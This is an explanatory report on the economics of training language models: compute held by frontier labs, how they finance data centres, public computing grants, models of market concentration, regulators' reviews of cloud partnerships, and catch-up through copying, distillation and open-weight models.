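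Both claims can therefore be true, and much depends on how developers pay. A price per book or per page is the same for a university as for OpenAI, so it is harder for the university to afford. Under a royalty, a group that earns nothing from its model would pay little, and a company with billions in sales would pay a lot. So far, though, most of the known payments have been lump sums or fixed yearly fees, which large companies can afford most easily.

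## Who can pay: companies, non-profits, universities and states

Organisations that train on web text differ even more in the computing they can afford than in the licences they can buy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. *Mangosteen* (Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, 2025) describes a Thai corpus whose developers had 2,000 H100-hours in all, which OpenAI's chips could supply in about four seconds. Smaller companies, non-profits and publicly funded projects fall between the two.

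### The five largest developers

Epoch AI's estimates, published in September 2026, cover the chips that five frontier developers use for research, training and inference. Epoch AI converts the different kinds of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the AI labs inside Google and Meta, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

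| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The width of each range depends on what the company has disclosed. OpenAI told investors that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips matched Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave nearly the same estimate, 1.64 million, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

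The other estimates rest on weaker evidence. The one for Anthropic comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI, its competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI estimated how many chips each company had running, then guessed the AI lab's share, at 32 to 67 per cent for Google and 33 to 81 per cent for Meta. Both companies use much of the rest to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and Google also rents chips to customers, including Anthropic.

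The five developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, as Epoch AI had already argued in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026). Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If new chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running, and the five medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of them. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the share rises to just over half. Smaller language model companies, image and video generators, robotics and biology use some of the rest.

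That share may not stay low. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI calculates that two companies starting at 20 per cent and growing a third faster than the world total would reach about 80 per cent within five years. World spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so neither rate is likely to last that long.

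### How the largest developers pay

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of these chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Renting lets a developer pay for chips as it uses them instead of buying them upfront. At $40,000 a chip, Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 would have cost about $48 billion to buy, seven times the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing that year. The actual price would be lower, since many of Anthropic's chips are cheaper designs by Amazon and Google.

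Google pays no margin to a cloud company, and Epoch AI thinks Google's cost may be under $1 per H100-equivalent hour, less than half of what outside customers usually pay.

Sales now cover a large part of developers' computing rent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than $40 billion in August 2026, and Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*. But cloud companies want multi-year commitments, and new data centres need money long before they bring in revenue, so developers also depend on lenders and suppliers.

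In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to spend $50 billion on data centres in the United States, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026 lenders had committed nearly $50 billion for the plan, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). About $34.5 billion of this was for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, and about $15.2 billion was for five data centres.

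Anthropic leases the chips for five years from a company created to borrow money from investors and buy them. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, covers part of any remaining loss. The debt has three parts with different risks.

| Part | Amount | Interest rate | Covered by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
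| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Investors in the B part are also repaid last, so their higher rate compensates them for two risks. The 2.75-point gap is therefore the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth to the A2 investors, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom puts up no cash at the start, and its possible loss is reportedly limited to $29 billion.

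The data centres are financed in a similar way. At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 per cent to construct the buildings. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent them for at least ten years and supply the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can take over the lease or pay off part of the debt. In return, Google received the right to buy TeraWulf shares.

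Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop the largest developers from growing in the near term. The evidence is good for Anthropic, whose revenue rose more than fivefold within months of the announcement, but it doesn't extend far beyond companies in that position. Broadcom supports 87 per cent of the chip debt because it profits when Anthropic uses more of the chips it supplies. A supplier has no such incentive to support a non-profit that needs a thousand chips for two months, so the non-profit has to pay in cash or find a donor.

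### Smaller companies

A second group of companies spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year instead of billions. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025, enough to rent about 12,000 H100s for the year at $2 an hour each. That much compute was enough to develop models close to the frontier, especially with efficient designs. DeepSeek also belongs in this group, although its total spending is unknown.

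Start-ups below this level often depend on investors or governments. In April 2026 the UK offered selected start-ups up to one million GPU-hours each on public supercomputers, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Six companies received the first grants, and the government secured an option to invest in several of them. One of the six, Cosine, received 500,000 GPU-hours to train a coding model (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). At $2 an hour, that grant is worth $1 million, which is less than Z.ai spends on R&D compute in two days.

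Another recipient, Prima Mente, is building models to diagnose dementia. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes its latest as a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 80 trillion tokens, with access to one million GPU-hours. These figures are inconsistent for an ordinary dense model, which would need about 34 million GPU-hours by the usual formula. The model may use only a small part of its parameters for each token, or the 80 trillion tokens may be the data collected rather than the amount processed in training.

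### Non-profits and public models

The Allen Institute for AI is the clearest example of a non-profit that can train a competitive model and publish everything. The $2.75 million for its largest Olmo 3 model is the cost at market rates, and the project also used public supercomputers and donated cloud time. The institute has a permanent staff, so it can reuse its software and trial results for the next model, which most one-off academic projects can't do.

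Marin, an open project led from Stanford University, received free time on Google's own chips through a programme for researchers. Its first model, released in 2025, has eight billion parameters and was trained on about 12.7 trillion tokens. By the formula, that takes about 430,000 H100-hours, worth $860,000. Researchers who rely on such donations depend on the donor's timetable and have to write software for the donor's chips.

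Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of FineWeb. The formula gives 4.4 million GPU-hours, or $8.8 million, for that run alone. The universities could train it because the supercomputing centre already had Alps, a machine with more than 10,000 suitable chips. Their main sacrifice was the other research that Alps could have been used for in those weeks.

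The EU is attempting something similar across many countries. In December 2025 the OpenEuroLLM project, which is preparing open models for all the official EU languages, received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four public supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM (2025)). That is more than twice what Apertus's final run needed, so the project can run experiments that most public projects have to skip. It plans to use the hours mostly on smaller models that will settle the design of the larger ones.

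### One trial for a Thai model

Mangosteen contains 47.4 billion tokens of Thai text, mostly from Common Crawl and an existing multilingual corpus based on it. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues adapted the cleaning rules to Thai, which puts no spaces between words and rarely ends a sentence with a full stop. They also trained classifiers to remove gambling sites, which are illegal in Thailand. On raw Common Crawl pages, these steps reduced 202 million documents to 25 million.

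Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues tested the rules by training a model with 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from each of seven versions of the data. Judging by Li and colleagues' smallest runs, each test would take only about 10 GPU-hours. But models this small could not do the reading comprehension tasks in the benchmarks, so the team had to judge the data by a few simpler tasks.

The results also look noisy. The average score on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, fell from 17.6 to 12.3 after deduplication and rose to 17.8 after the next filter, which removed only about 3 per cent of the documents. Repeating each test several times would have shown whether deduplication caused the drop. Running each test five times would have taken about 350 GPU-hours, a sixth of the allocation.

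Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues wrote that their allocation of 2,000 GPU-hours gave them "effectively one full trial". The main run used the full corpus and took 64 H100s about 36 hours, or 2,330 GPU-hours, slightly more than the allocation they reported. They continued training SEA-LION v3, an eight-billion-parameter model for Southeast Asia that descends from Meta's Llama 3.1. By the formula, training the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on its 15 trillion tokens takes about 500,000 GPU-hours, so the project relied on earlier computing about 250 times the size of its allocation.

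The finished model scored 43.4 on SEA-HELM, against 39.3 for SEA-LION v3. But its safety score fell from 17.2 to 6.6, and it did worse at language understanding on a second benchmark. Another run with different settings might have avoided some of this, but the group had no hours left.

The whole allocation would cost $4,000 at $2 an hour, or about $5,900 at the November 2026 price. Many research grants could cover that, so the shortage is partly a problem of access. Universities often find it harder than companies do to rent 64 linked chips for two days, and a group that has to apply for computing usually gets one attempt per application.

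Some university groups are limited more by the amount of text available than by the cost of computing. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 41 billion tokens that Vinagre and colleagues extracted from the Portuguese web archive would be enough for a model of about two billion parameters. Training it would take about 350 GPU-hours, or $700, and far less effort than the weeks of processing that produced the corpus. A model that size would be weak by current standards, so groups working in smaller languages have good reason to start from someone else's larger model.

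The table compares these projects by the time OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would need to supply the same number of GPU-hours.

| Project | GPU-hours | Time on OpenAI's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, R&D compute for a year | 108 million, at $2 an hour | 2.6 days |
| OpenEuroLLM, grant | 10 million | 6 hours |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 4.4 million, by the formula | 2.5 hours |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1.4 million | 47 minutes |
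| Marin, 8 billion parameters | 430,000, by the formula | 15 minutes |
| Mangosteen, whole project | 2,000 | 4 seconds |

### Public computing programmes

Governments run several programmes that give researchers free use of AI chips. The UK publishes the most detail about grant sizes. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists mainly of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened in July 2025 and cost £225 million. The supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Each chip is about as fast as an H100, and running them all for a year gives about 48 million GPU-hours.

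Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects in its first year, averaging at most 48,000 GPU-hours each. The University of Bristol reports that every call for applications has been oversubscribed. A team in Manchester and London used 50,000 GPU-hours to build more than 600 models for financial forecasting, and a Bristol group used 180,000 to analyse video. UK-LLM, which builds language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, has used more than 500,000 GPU-hours.

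Applicants choose a route according to the size of their project. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from the UK's public research funder, UKRI, describes the route for the smallest projects, and the UK government's *AI open access call* describes the route for the largest.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Total available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for beginners and tests | up to 10,000 | 3 months | not fixed |
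| Rapid Access, for small and medium companies | up to 20,000 | 3 months | not fixed |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 2 million |
| Open access call, summer 2026 | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | up to 8 million |

The last call could support 160 projects of the smallest size, or five of the largest. Applicants review each other's proposals, and a partial lottery decides between those of similar quality. Successful teams receive computing but no money, so they have to fund salaries from other sources. Companies must also show that they are paying a share of the project's costs.

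The UK is adding capacity. In June 2026, Cambridge replaced its Dawn supercomputer, which had supported more than 350 projects, with Zenith, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reports that the £36 million upgrade was to make the centre six times as powerful. The government plans to expand the whole programme at least twentyfold by 2030. At the end of 2025, OpenAI already had about 320 times the capacity of Isambard-AI.

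European countries pool their machines through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has bought 12 supercomputers. Its largest grants of computing time go to a few projects. In 2024 four start-ups shared 8 million hours on the supercomputers LUMI and Leonardo, according to LUMI. A later competition offered one project up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total capacity for a year to train a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters (EuroHPC JU, 2026). A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won it in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

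Whether 2.5 per cent is enough depends on the model's design. Jupiter, EuroHPC's machine in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, and using 2.5 per cent of them for a year would provide about 5.3 million GPU-hours. A dense model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would need about 13.5 million. A mixture-of-experts model as efficient as DeepSeek-V3 would need about 2.8 million, and the competition's organisers encouraged such designs.

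Europe is planning larger machines. LUMI-AI, in Finland, will cost €387.8 million, according to *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond* (Helenius, 2026). In July 2026 EuroHPC JU also invited bids to build "AI gigafactories".

 

Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call* lists up to seven projects. The EU would pay up to €500 million towards each of four smaller projects and up to €1 billion towards each of three larger ones, and member states would match its contributions. The EU's share could reach €5 billion, about a tenth of the debt behind Anthropic's data centre plan.

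The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource since 2024. The pilot has supported more than 800 projects with help from over 25 companies and non-profits. NSF is now setting up a permanent operations centre in San Diego. NSF says one partner, the cloud company Voltage Park, contributed a million H100-hours. Shared equally among 800 projects, that would be 1,250 hours each, less than the Mangosteen group had, though other partners also contribute.

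Geography also limits what governments can offer. About 72 per cent of the AI computing installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent, much of which belongs to companies.

### What a grant can train

The cost formula also gives the largest model that a grant can train. At 40 per cent utilisation and 20 tokens per parameter, that model has

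N ≈ √(GPU-hours × 1.2 × 10^16)

parameters. The last column of the table shows how much text a team could use if it trained a seven-billion-parameter model instead.

| Grant | GPU-hours | Largest model at 20 tokens per parameter | Tokens for that model | Tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mangosteen | 2,000 | 5 billion | 97 billion | 68 billion |
| UK Gateway, maximum | 10,000 | 11 billion | 220 billion | 340 billion |
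| UK open access, minimum | 50,000 | 24 billion | 490 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| UK open access, maximum | 1.4 million | 130 billion | 2.6 trillion | 47 trillion |
| OpenEuroLLM | 10 million | 340 billion | 6.9 trillion | 340 trillion |

The 50,000-hour grant is close to the average for Isambard-AI. It is enough to train a model the size of GPT-NeoX-20B on two passes over the Pile, so an ordinary academic project can now repeat a training run for which EleutherAI needed a donated cluster in 2022. Spread over six months, the grant would run about 11 chips continuously.

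These are upper limits, because they assume the team spends every hour on one successful run. A team that keeps half of a 50,000-hour grant for trials can train a model of about 17 billion parameters. If it used only a tenth of its hours for the final run, as OpenAI did in 2024, the model would have fewer than 8 billion. The estimate in the OpenEuroLLM row is also too high, because part of that grant is on older chips. The chips in Leonardo have about a third of an H100's peak speed.

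A long training run for a small model, with seven billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, takes about 440,000 GPU-hours, nine times the average grant. The largest UK grant would just cover the 1.38 million GPU-hours needed to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, leaving almost nothing for developing the training recipe. DeepSeek-V3's final training run would take two grants of that size.

No current public grant provides nearly enough computing time for a frontier training run. By Epoch AI's middle estimates, GPT-4.5's final run took about 187 million GPU-hours, which would occupy all of Isambard-AI for nearly four years. UK grants also last at most 12 months, so a team that wants the public to use its model after that has to find other chips to run it on.

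## What the costs do to competition

A language model is expensive to develop but costs very little to copy. After training, the developer can load the same parameters onto any number of servers, and the main further expense is the computing for each answer. Development is therefore a fixed cost, the same for a thousand customers or a billion, while answering requests is a variable cost that rises with use. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that this combination gives the market a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could.

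Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $1 to run for every million tokens. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens has an average cost of $11 per million, while one that sells a hundred times as many has an average cost of $1.10. A newcomer with an equally good model but few customers would have to charge ten times as much or lose money.

Sales also pay for the next model. A company with $50 billion in revenue can spend $10 billion of it on research, while a company with $1 billion in revenue has to raise that money from investors. If the extra spending produces a better model, the larger company gains more customers and can spend even more. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build, so a newcomer must also commit money long before it has anything to sell.

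### How many firms a market can support

A small model shows how the fixed cost limits the number of firms. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on language models, whatever the price. That is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning, at an annual rate, in the summer of 2026. In Cournot's model of competition, a standard one in economics, *n* identical firms each decide how much to sell. When total spending is fixed, each firm keeps 1/*n* of its revenue after paying its running costs. Each firm sells $100 billion ÷ *n*, so it has $100 billion ÷ *n*² left to pay the fixed cost. The largest number of firms that can all break even is therefore

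n ≈ √(market size ÷ fixed cost per firm), rounded down.

| Fixed cost per firm per year | Firms the market supports | Sales per firm | Share of revenue left after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 31 | $3.2 billion | 3% |
| $1 billion | 10 | $10 billion | 10% |
| $4 billion | 5 | $20 billion | 20% |
| $10 billion | 3 | $33 billion | 33% |
| $25 billion | 2 | $50 billion | 50% |

Raising the fixed cost from $100 million to $10 billion cuts the number of firms from 31 to 3. Customers also pay more, because the remaining firms keep a third of their revenue instead of a thirtieth.

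The number of firms the market can support depends on which spending counts as the fixed cost. If it is only a final training run like GPT-4.5's, at about $390 million, the market would support 16 firms. But a developer also has to pay for experiments. Anthropic was spending about $12 billion a year on R&D compute in the first half of 2026, and with a fixed cost of that size the market would support two.

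In practice, at least five companies are spending on that scale. Google and Meta can pay with advertising revenue, and investors cover other developers' losses because they expect the market to grow. The companies' products also differ, and the $100 billion excludes everyone else's sales.

Over time, the number of firms depends on whether the market grows as fast as the fixed cost. If R&D budgets rose 3.5-fold a year, as the cost of frontier training runs has, and customers' spending stayed flat, the number of firms would fall by almost half every year. If spending grew just as fast, the number would not change. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown more than 3.5-fold a year.

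### Why price wars may not last

Vipra and Korinek wrote the first version of their paper in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. In the revised version, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), they counted 16 labs with models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. The top two models, from OpenAI and Google, were 37 points apart, so users would prefer OpenAI's answer only about 55 per cent of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in less than 20 months.

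Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling near-identical products undercut each other until the price only just covers the running cost. They cite observers who thought the leading labs' prices barely covered that cost. Buyers benefit, but no firm recovers any of the fixed cost of development, so if two identical firms competed this way, only one could survive in the long run.

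Low prices in 2024 were therefore weak evidence that the market would stay competitive. Korinek and Vipra still warn that economies of scale may increase concentration, and they discuss the risk that the market tips towards one leader. But they note that a rich newcomer could enter quickly. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding.

### What competition authorities found

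Competition authorities have looked mainly at the cloud companies that supply the computing. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total, and all three also develop their own AI models.

In return for their investments, the cloud companies received shares in the developers, rights to some of their revenue and the developers' promises to spend billions of dollars on cloud services, so part of each investment came back to the investor as cloud revenue. Some agreements also gave the cloud companies consultation rights, some control or exclusivity. The developers received large amounts of discounted computing.

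FTC staff listed three possible effects on competition.

- Other developers might find it harder to get chips or engineers. An employee of one cloud company wrote that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and that this encouraged hoarding.
- The AI developers might find it hard to leave, because of their spending commitments, limits on working with other clouds and the time it takes to move software to different chips.
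- The cloud companies could see the developers' models, methods, chip plans and sales. One called this a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

The cost of moving the text accounts for little of the effect on competition. At Amazon's published transfer prices, sending 15 trillion tokens (60 TB) to another cloud would cost about $4,700.

The FTC's commissioners disagreed about how much the study showed. Ferguson voted to publish it but objected to its list of possible effects (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, he argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and pointed out that the staff had not analysed the effect on competition. He also thought that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the largest technology companies.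 On that view, the main danger is that those companies gain control of the developers who could displace them.

The objection about evidence is fair, because the study describes terms that could shut out rivals but does not show that they did. It was also not an enforcement case, and President Trump took office three days after its release. In August 2025 the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* still described its significance under the new administration as uncertain. Since then, the financial ties have grown. Google, for example, is Anthropic's supplier, investor and competitor, and its support for the Lake Mariner data centre also makes it Anthropic's guarantor.

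The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships and decided in 2024 and 2025 that none qualified for investigation as a merger. It has since turned to Microsoft's business software, with an investigation into whether the company has "strategic market status", a designation that lets the CMA set rules for a company's conduct. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) reports that respondents to the investigation raised AI among other subjects. In October, *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition watchdog* (Hale, 2026) reported that Microsoft could receive the designation.

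The European Commission has gone furthest. On 8 December 2026 it named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to come under the law, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026). The two companies have six months to comply. They must make it easier for customers to move their data and let them switch between software services offered through the companies' clouds. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

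The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gives the reasons. Neither service met the law's numerical thresholds, but both had many established customers who would find it costly to leave. The Commission also found that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud.

These rules may make it easier for developers to change suppliers, but they won't make a training run much cheaper. The Commission is still investigating whether the law suits cloud computing.

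### The falling cost of a given level of performance

The main argument against lasting concentration is that last year's best performance soon becomes cheap to match. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

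Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate of decline, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

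These figures measure what a customer pays for an answer of a given quality, not what it costs to train a model, so a developer can't use them to estimate the budget for a rival model. Some of the fall in price may also come from companies selling at a loss. Korinek and Vipra mention signs that some developers were doing this, although they add that it is hard to establish in a new industry.

Falling prices for answers of a given quality don't make the best model cheap. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose even as the price of a given level of performance fell. One likely reason is that newer models do much more computing per question.

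Separate, weaker evidence about training comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong that estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model falls. The average is about 60-fold a year, but a few extreme cases raise it well above the median of 16-fold. Both figures may be too high because the analysis leaves out commercial models whose training compute is unknown. If one of those reached a level of performance first, using less compute than the model counted as first, the later fall would be smaller.

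Even the median implies that a poorer developer can catch up with any particular model fairly soon. If the leader has *G* times as much compute, and the compute needed for a fixed level falls by a factor of *r* each year, the wait in years is

t = log G ÷ log r.

| Leader's advantage in compute | Wait if the need falls 16-fold a year | Wait if it falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | 3 months |
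| 10 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| 100 times | 20 months | 13 months |

The wait would be shorter if the follower's budget grew. But the leader also advances during the wait, so the follower reaches only the old frontier. As long as the leader keeps its lead in compute, the follower stays some months behind.

### Copying methods

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. It then examines whether companies with less compute can catch up by inventing better methods, copying them or learning from stronger models. Each approach closes the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one.

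Smaller companies probably can't make up for having less money by being more inventive. DeepSeek has produced methods that save a lot of compute, and a shortage of compute gives it a reason to look for them. But larger companies can test more ideas and pay researchers more. New researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Many of the most important advances, including the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and reasoning models, came from Google or OpenAI.

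Copying known methods is faster than discovering them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, one of those models, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

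A follower still needs time to work out which details matter and then to train its own model, which might take three months. Larger companies also read their rivals' papers and benefit from copying. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend a large share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that copying hasn't removed much of their research cost.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

A developer can also send questions to a stronger model and train its own model on the answers, a method usually called distillation. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of answers are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability. That is less than a thousandth of the text in the Olmo 3 mix. But scores fall as the receiving model gets smaller. The smaller models below are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

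| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The results depend strongly on the test. The smallest model keeps most of the score on the easier mathematics problems, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A company that looked only at MATH would conclude that it could match the leader with a tiny fraction of the compute. Epoch AI thinks the saving across many tests is several-fold, which would narrow a ten-fold gap but not close it.

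The best-known dispute over distillation began in early 2026, when Anthropic accused three of its competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers. It claims that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens, or some 7,700 per exchange. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $1 million, less than 1 per cent of what MiniMax spends on R&D compute in a year.

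The stronger company can limit distillation somewhat by closing suspicious accounts or offering its best model only to selected customers. A distilled model also usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task.

### Building on open-weight models

Starting from an open-weight model saves the most money, because someone else has already paid for the main training run. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues built their Thai model this way. Korinek and Vipra describe the price of such a model as zero, which is economically efficient because one person's copy leaves no less for anyone else.

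The supply of open models depends on companies that choose to give their models away. Meta, which earns its money from advertising, was late to language models and could gain a following by releasing Llama free. Llama's licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Meta has since moved towards closed models, though it plans to release open versions eventually. Alibaba has also shown signs of releasing fewer open models. Baidu, by contrast, opened its models after DeepSeek's success.

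Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant amount of time, even though the gap in training compute has grown. A company that builds on an open-weight model therefore starts some months behind and depends on someone else to release the next version.

### Competition at the frontier and behind it

Which labs lead has changed less than their order. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic led the LMSYS ranking in November 2024. All four were among the five largest users of AI computing at the end of 2025, and Meta, the fifth, was already in the top ten in 2024. Anthropic, which was fourth, now has one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Labs in the group can overtake each other, but xAI is the only recent newcomer, and Musk could afford to spend on the scale of the others.

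Chinese companies are the most likely to join the leading developers, but they are short of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known. The gap could also widen if the leading developers use their own models to speed up research, since they can run more copies of better models than anyone else.

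Competition is much stronger behind the frontier. Many companies can offer performance that only one or two offered a year earlier, which limits what the leaders can charge. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls by 66 per cent a quarter at first, and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level before competition and better technology bring the price down.

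A shorter lead makes the fixed cost harder to recover. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a model and can charge extra for it only until rivals catch up. To break even, it needs to earn $1 billion a month above its running costs if its lead lasts ten months, or $2 billion a month if it lasts five. Cheap imitation could therefore lower prices for most users while reducing the number of companies that can afford to build leading models.

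Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they seem, because the frontier companies' prices are also falling at each level of performance. A customer who would accept last year's quality can buy it from OpenAI at a much lower price, without running an open model. Anthropic's revenue grew while capable open-weight models were available free, which fits this view. Many customers evidently still pay for the best model they can get. If they stop, the leaders will have much more trouble financing their next training runs than their followers will.

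### What open corpora change

Open corpora such as FineWeb remove the cost of preparing text, which is a small part of a frontier developer's fixed costs. If it is 1 per cent of those costs, removing it raises the number of firms in the Cournot example by half a per cent. Frontier developers can also download FineWeb, so it gives newcomers no advantage over them.

Free, filtered text makes a much bigger difference to small developers, whose scoring and trial runs could otherwise cost as much as the training itself. It lets a university or start-up put nearly all its money into training, and it lets more groups release complete models that others can study and improve. The Allen Institute for AI could not have built Olmo 3 for around $2.75 million if it had needed to buy its text.

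Gans, in *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, distinguishes the markets for training data, for the input data a model needs when someone uses it, and for the model's predictions. Open corpora increase competition mainly in the first. They don't include the conversations that a company with many users collects, or the news archives and books it licenses. The FTC's staff left open how much such data puts other developers at a disadvantage.

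## What concentration means for oversight

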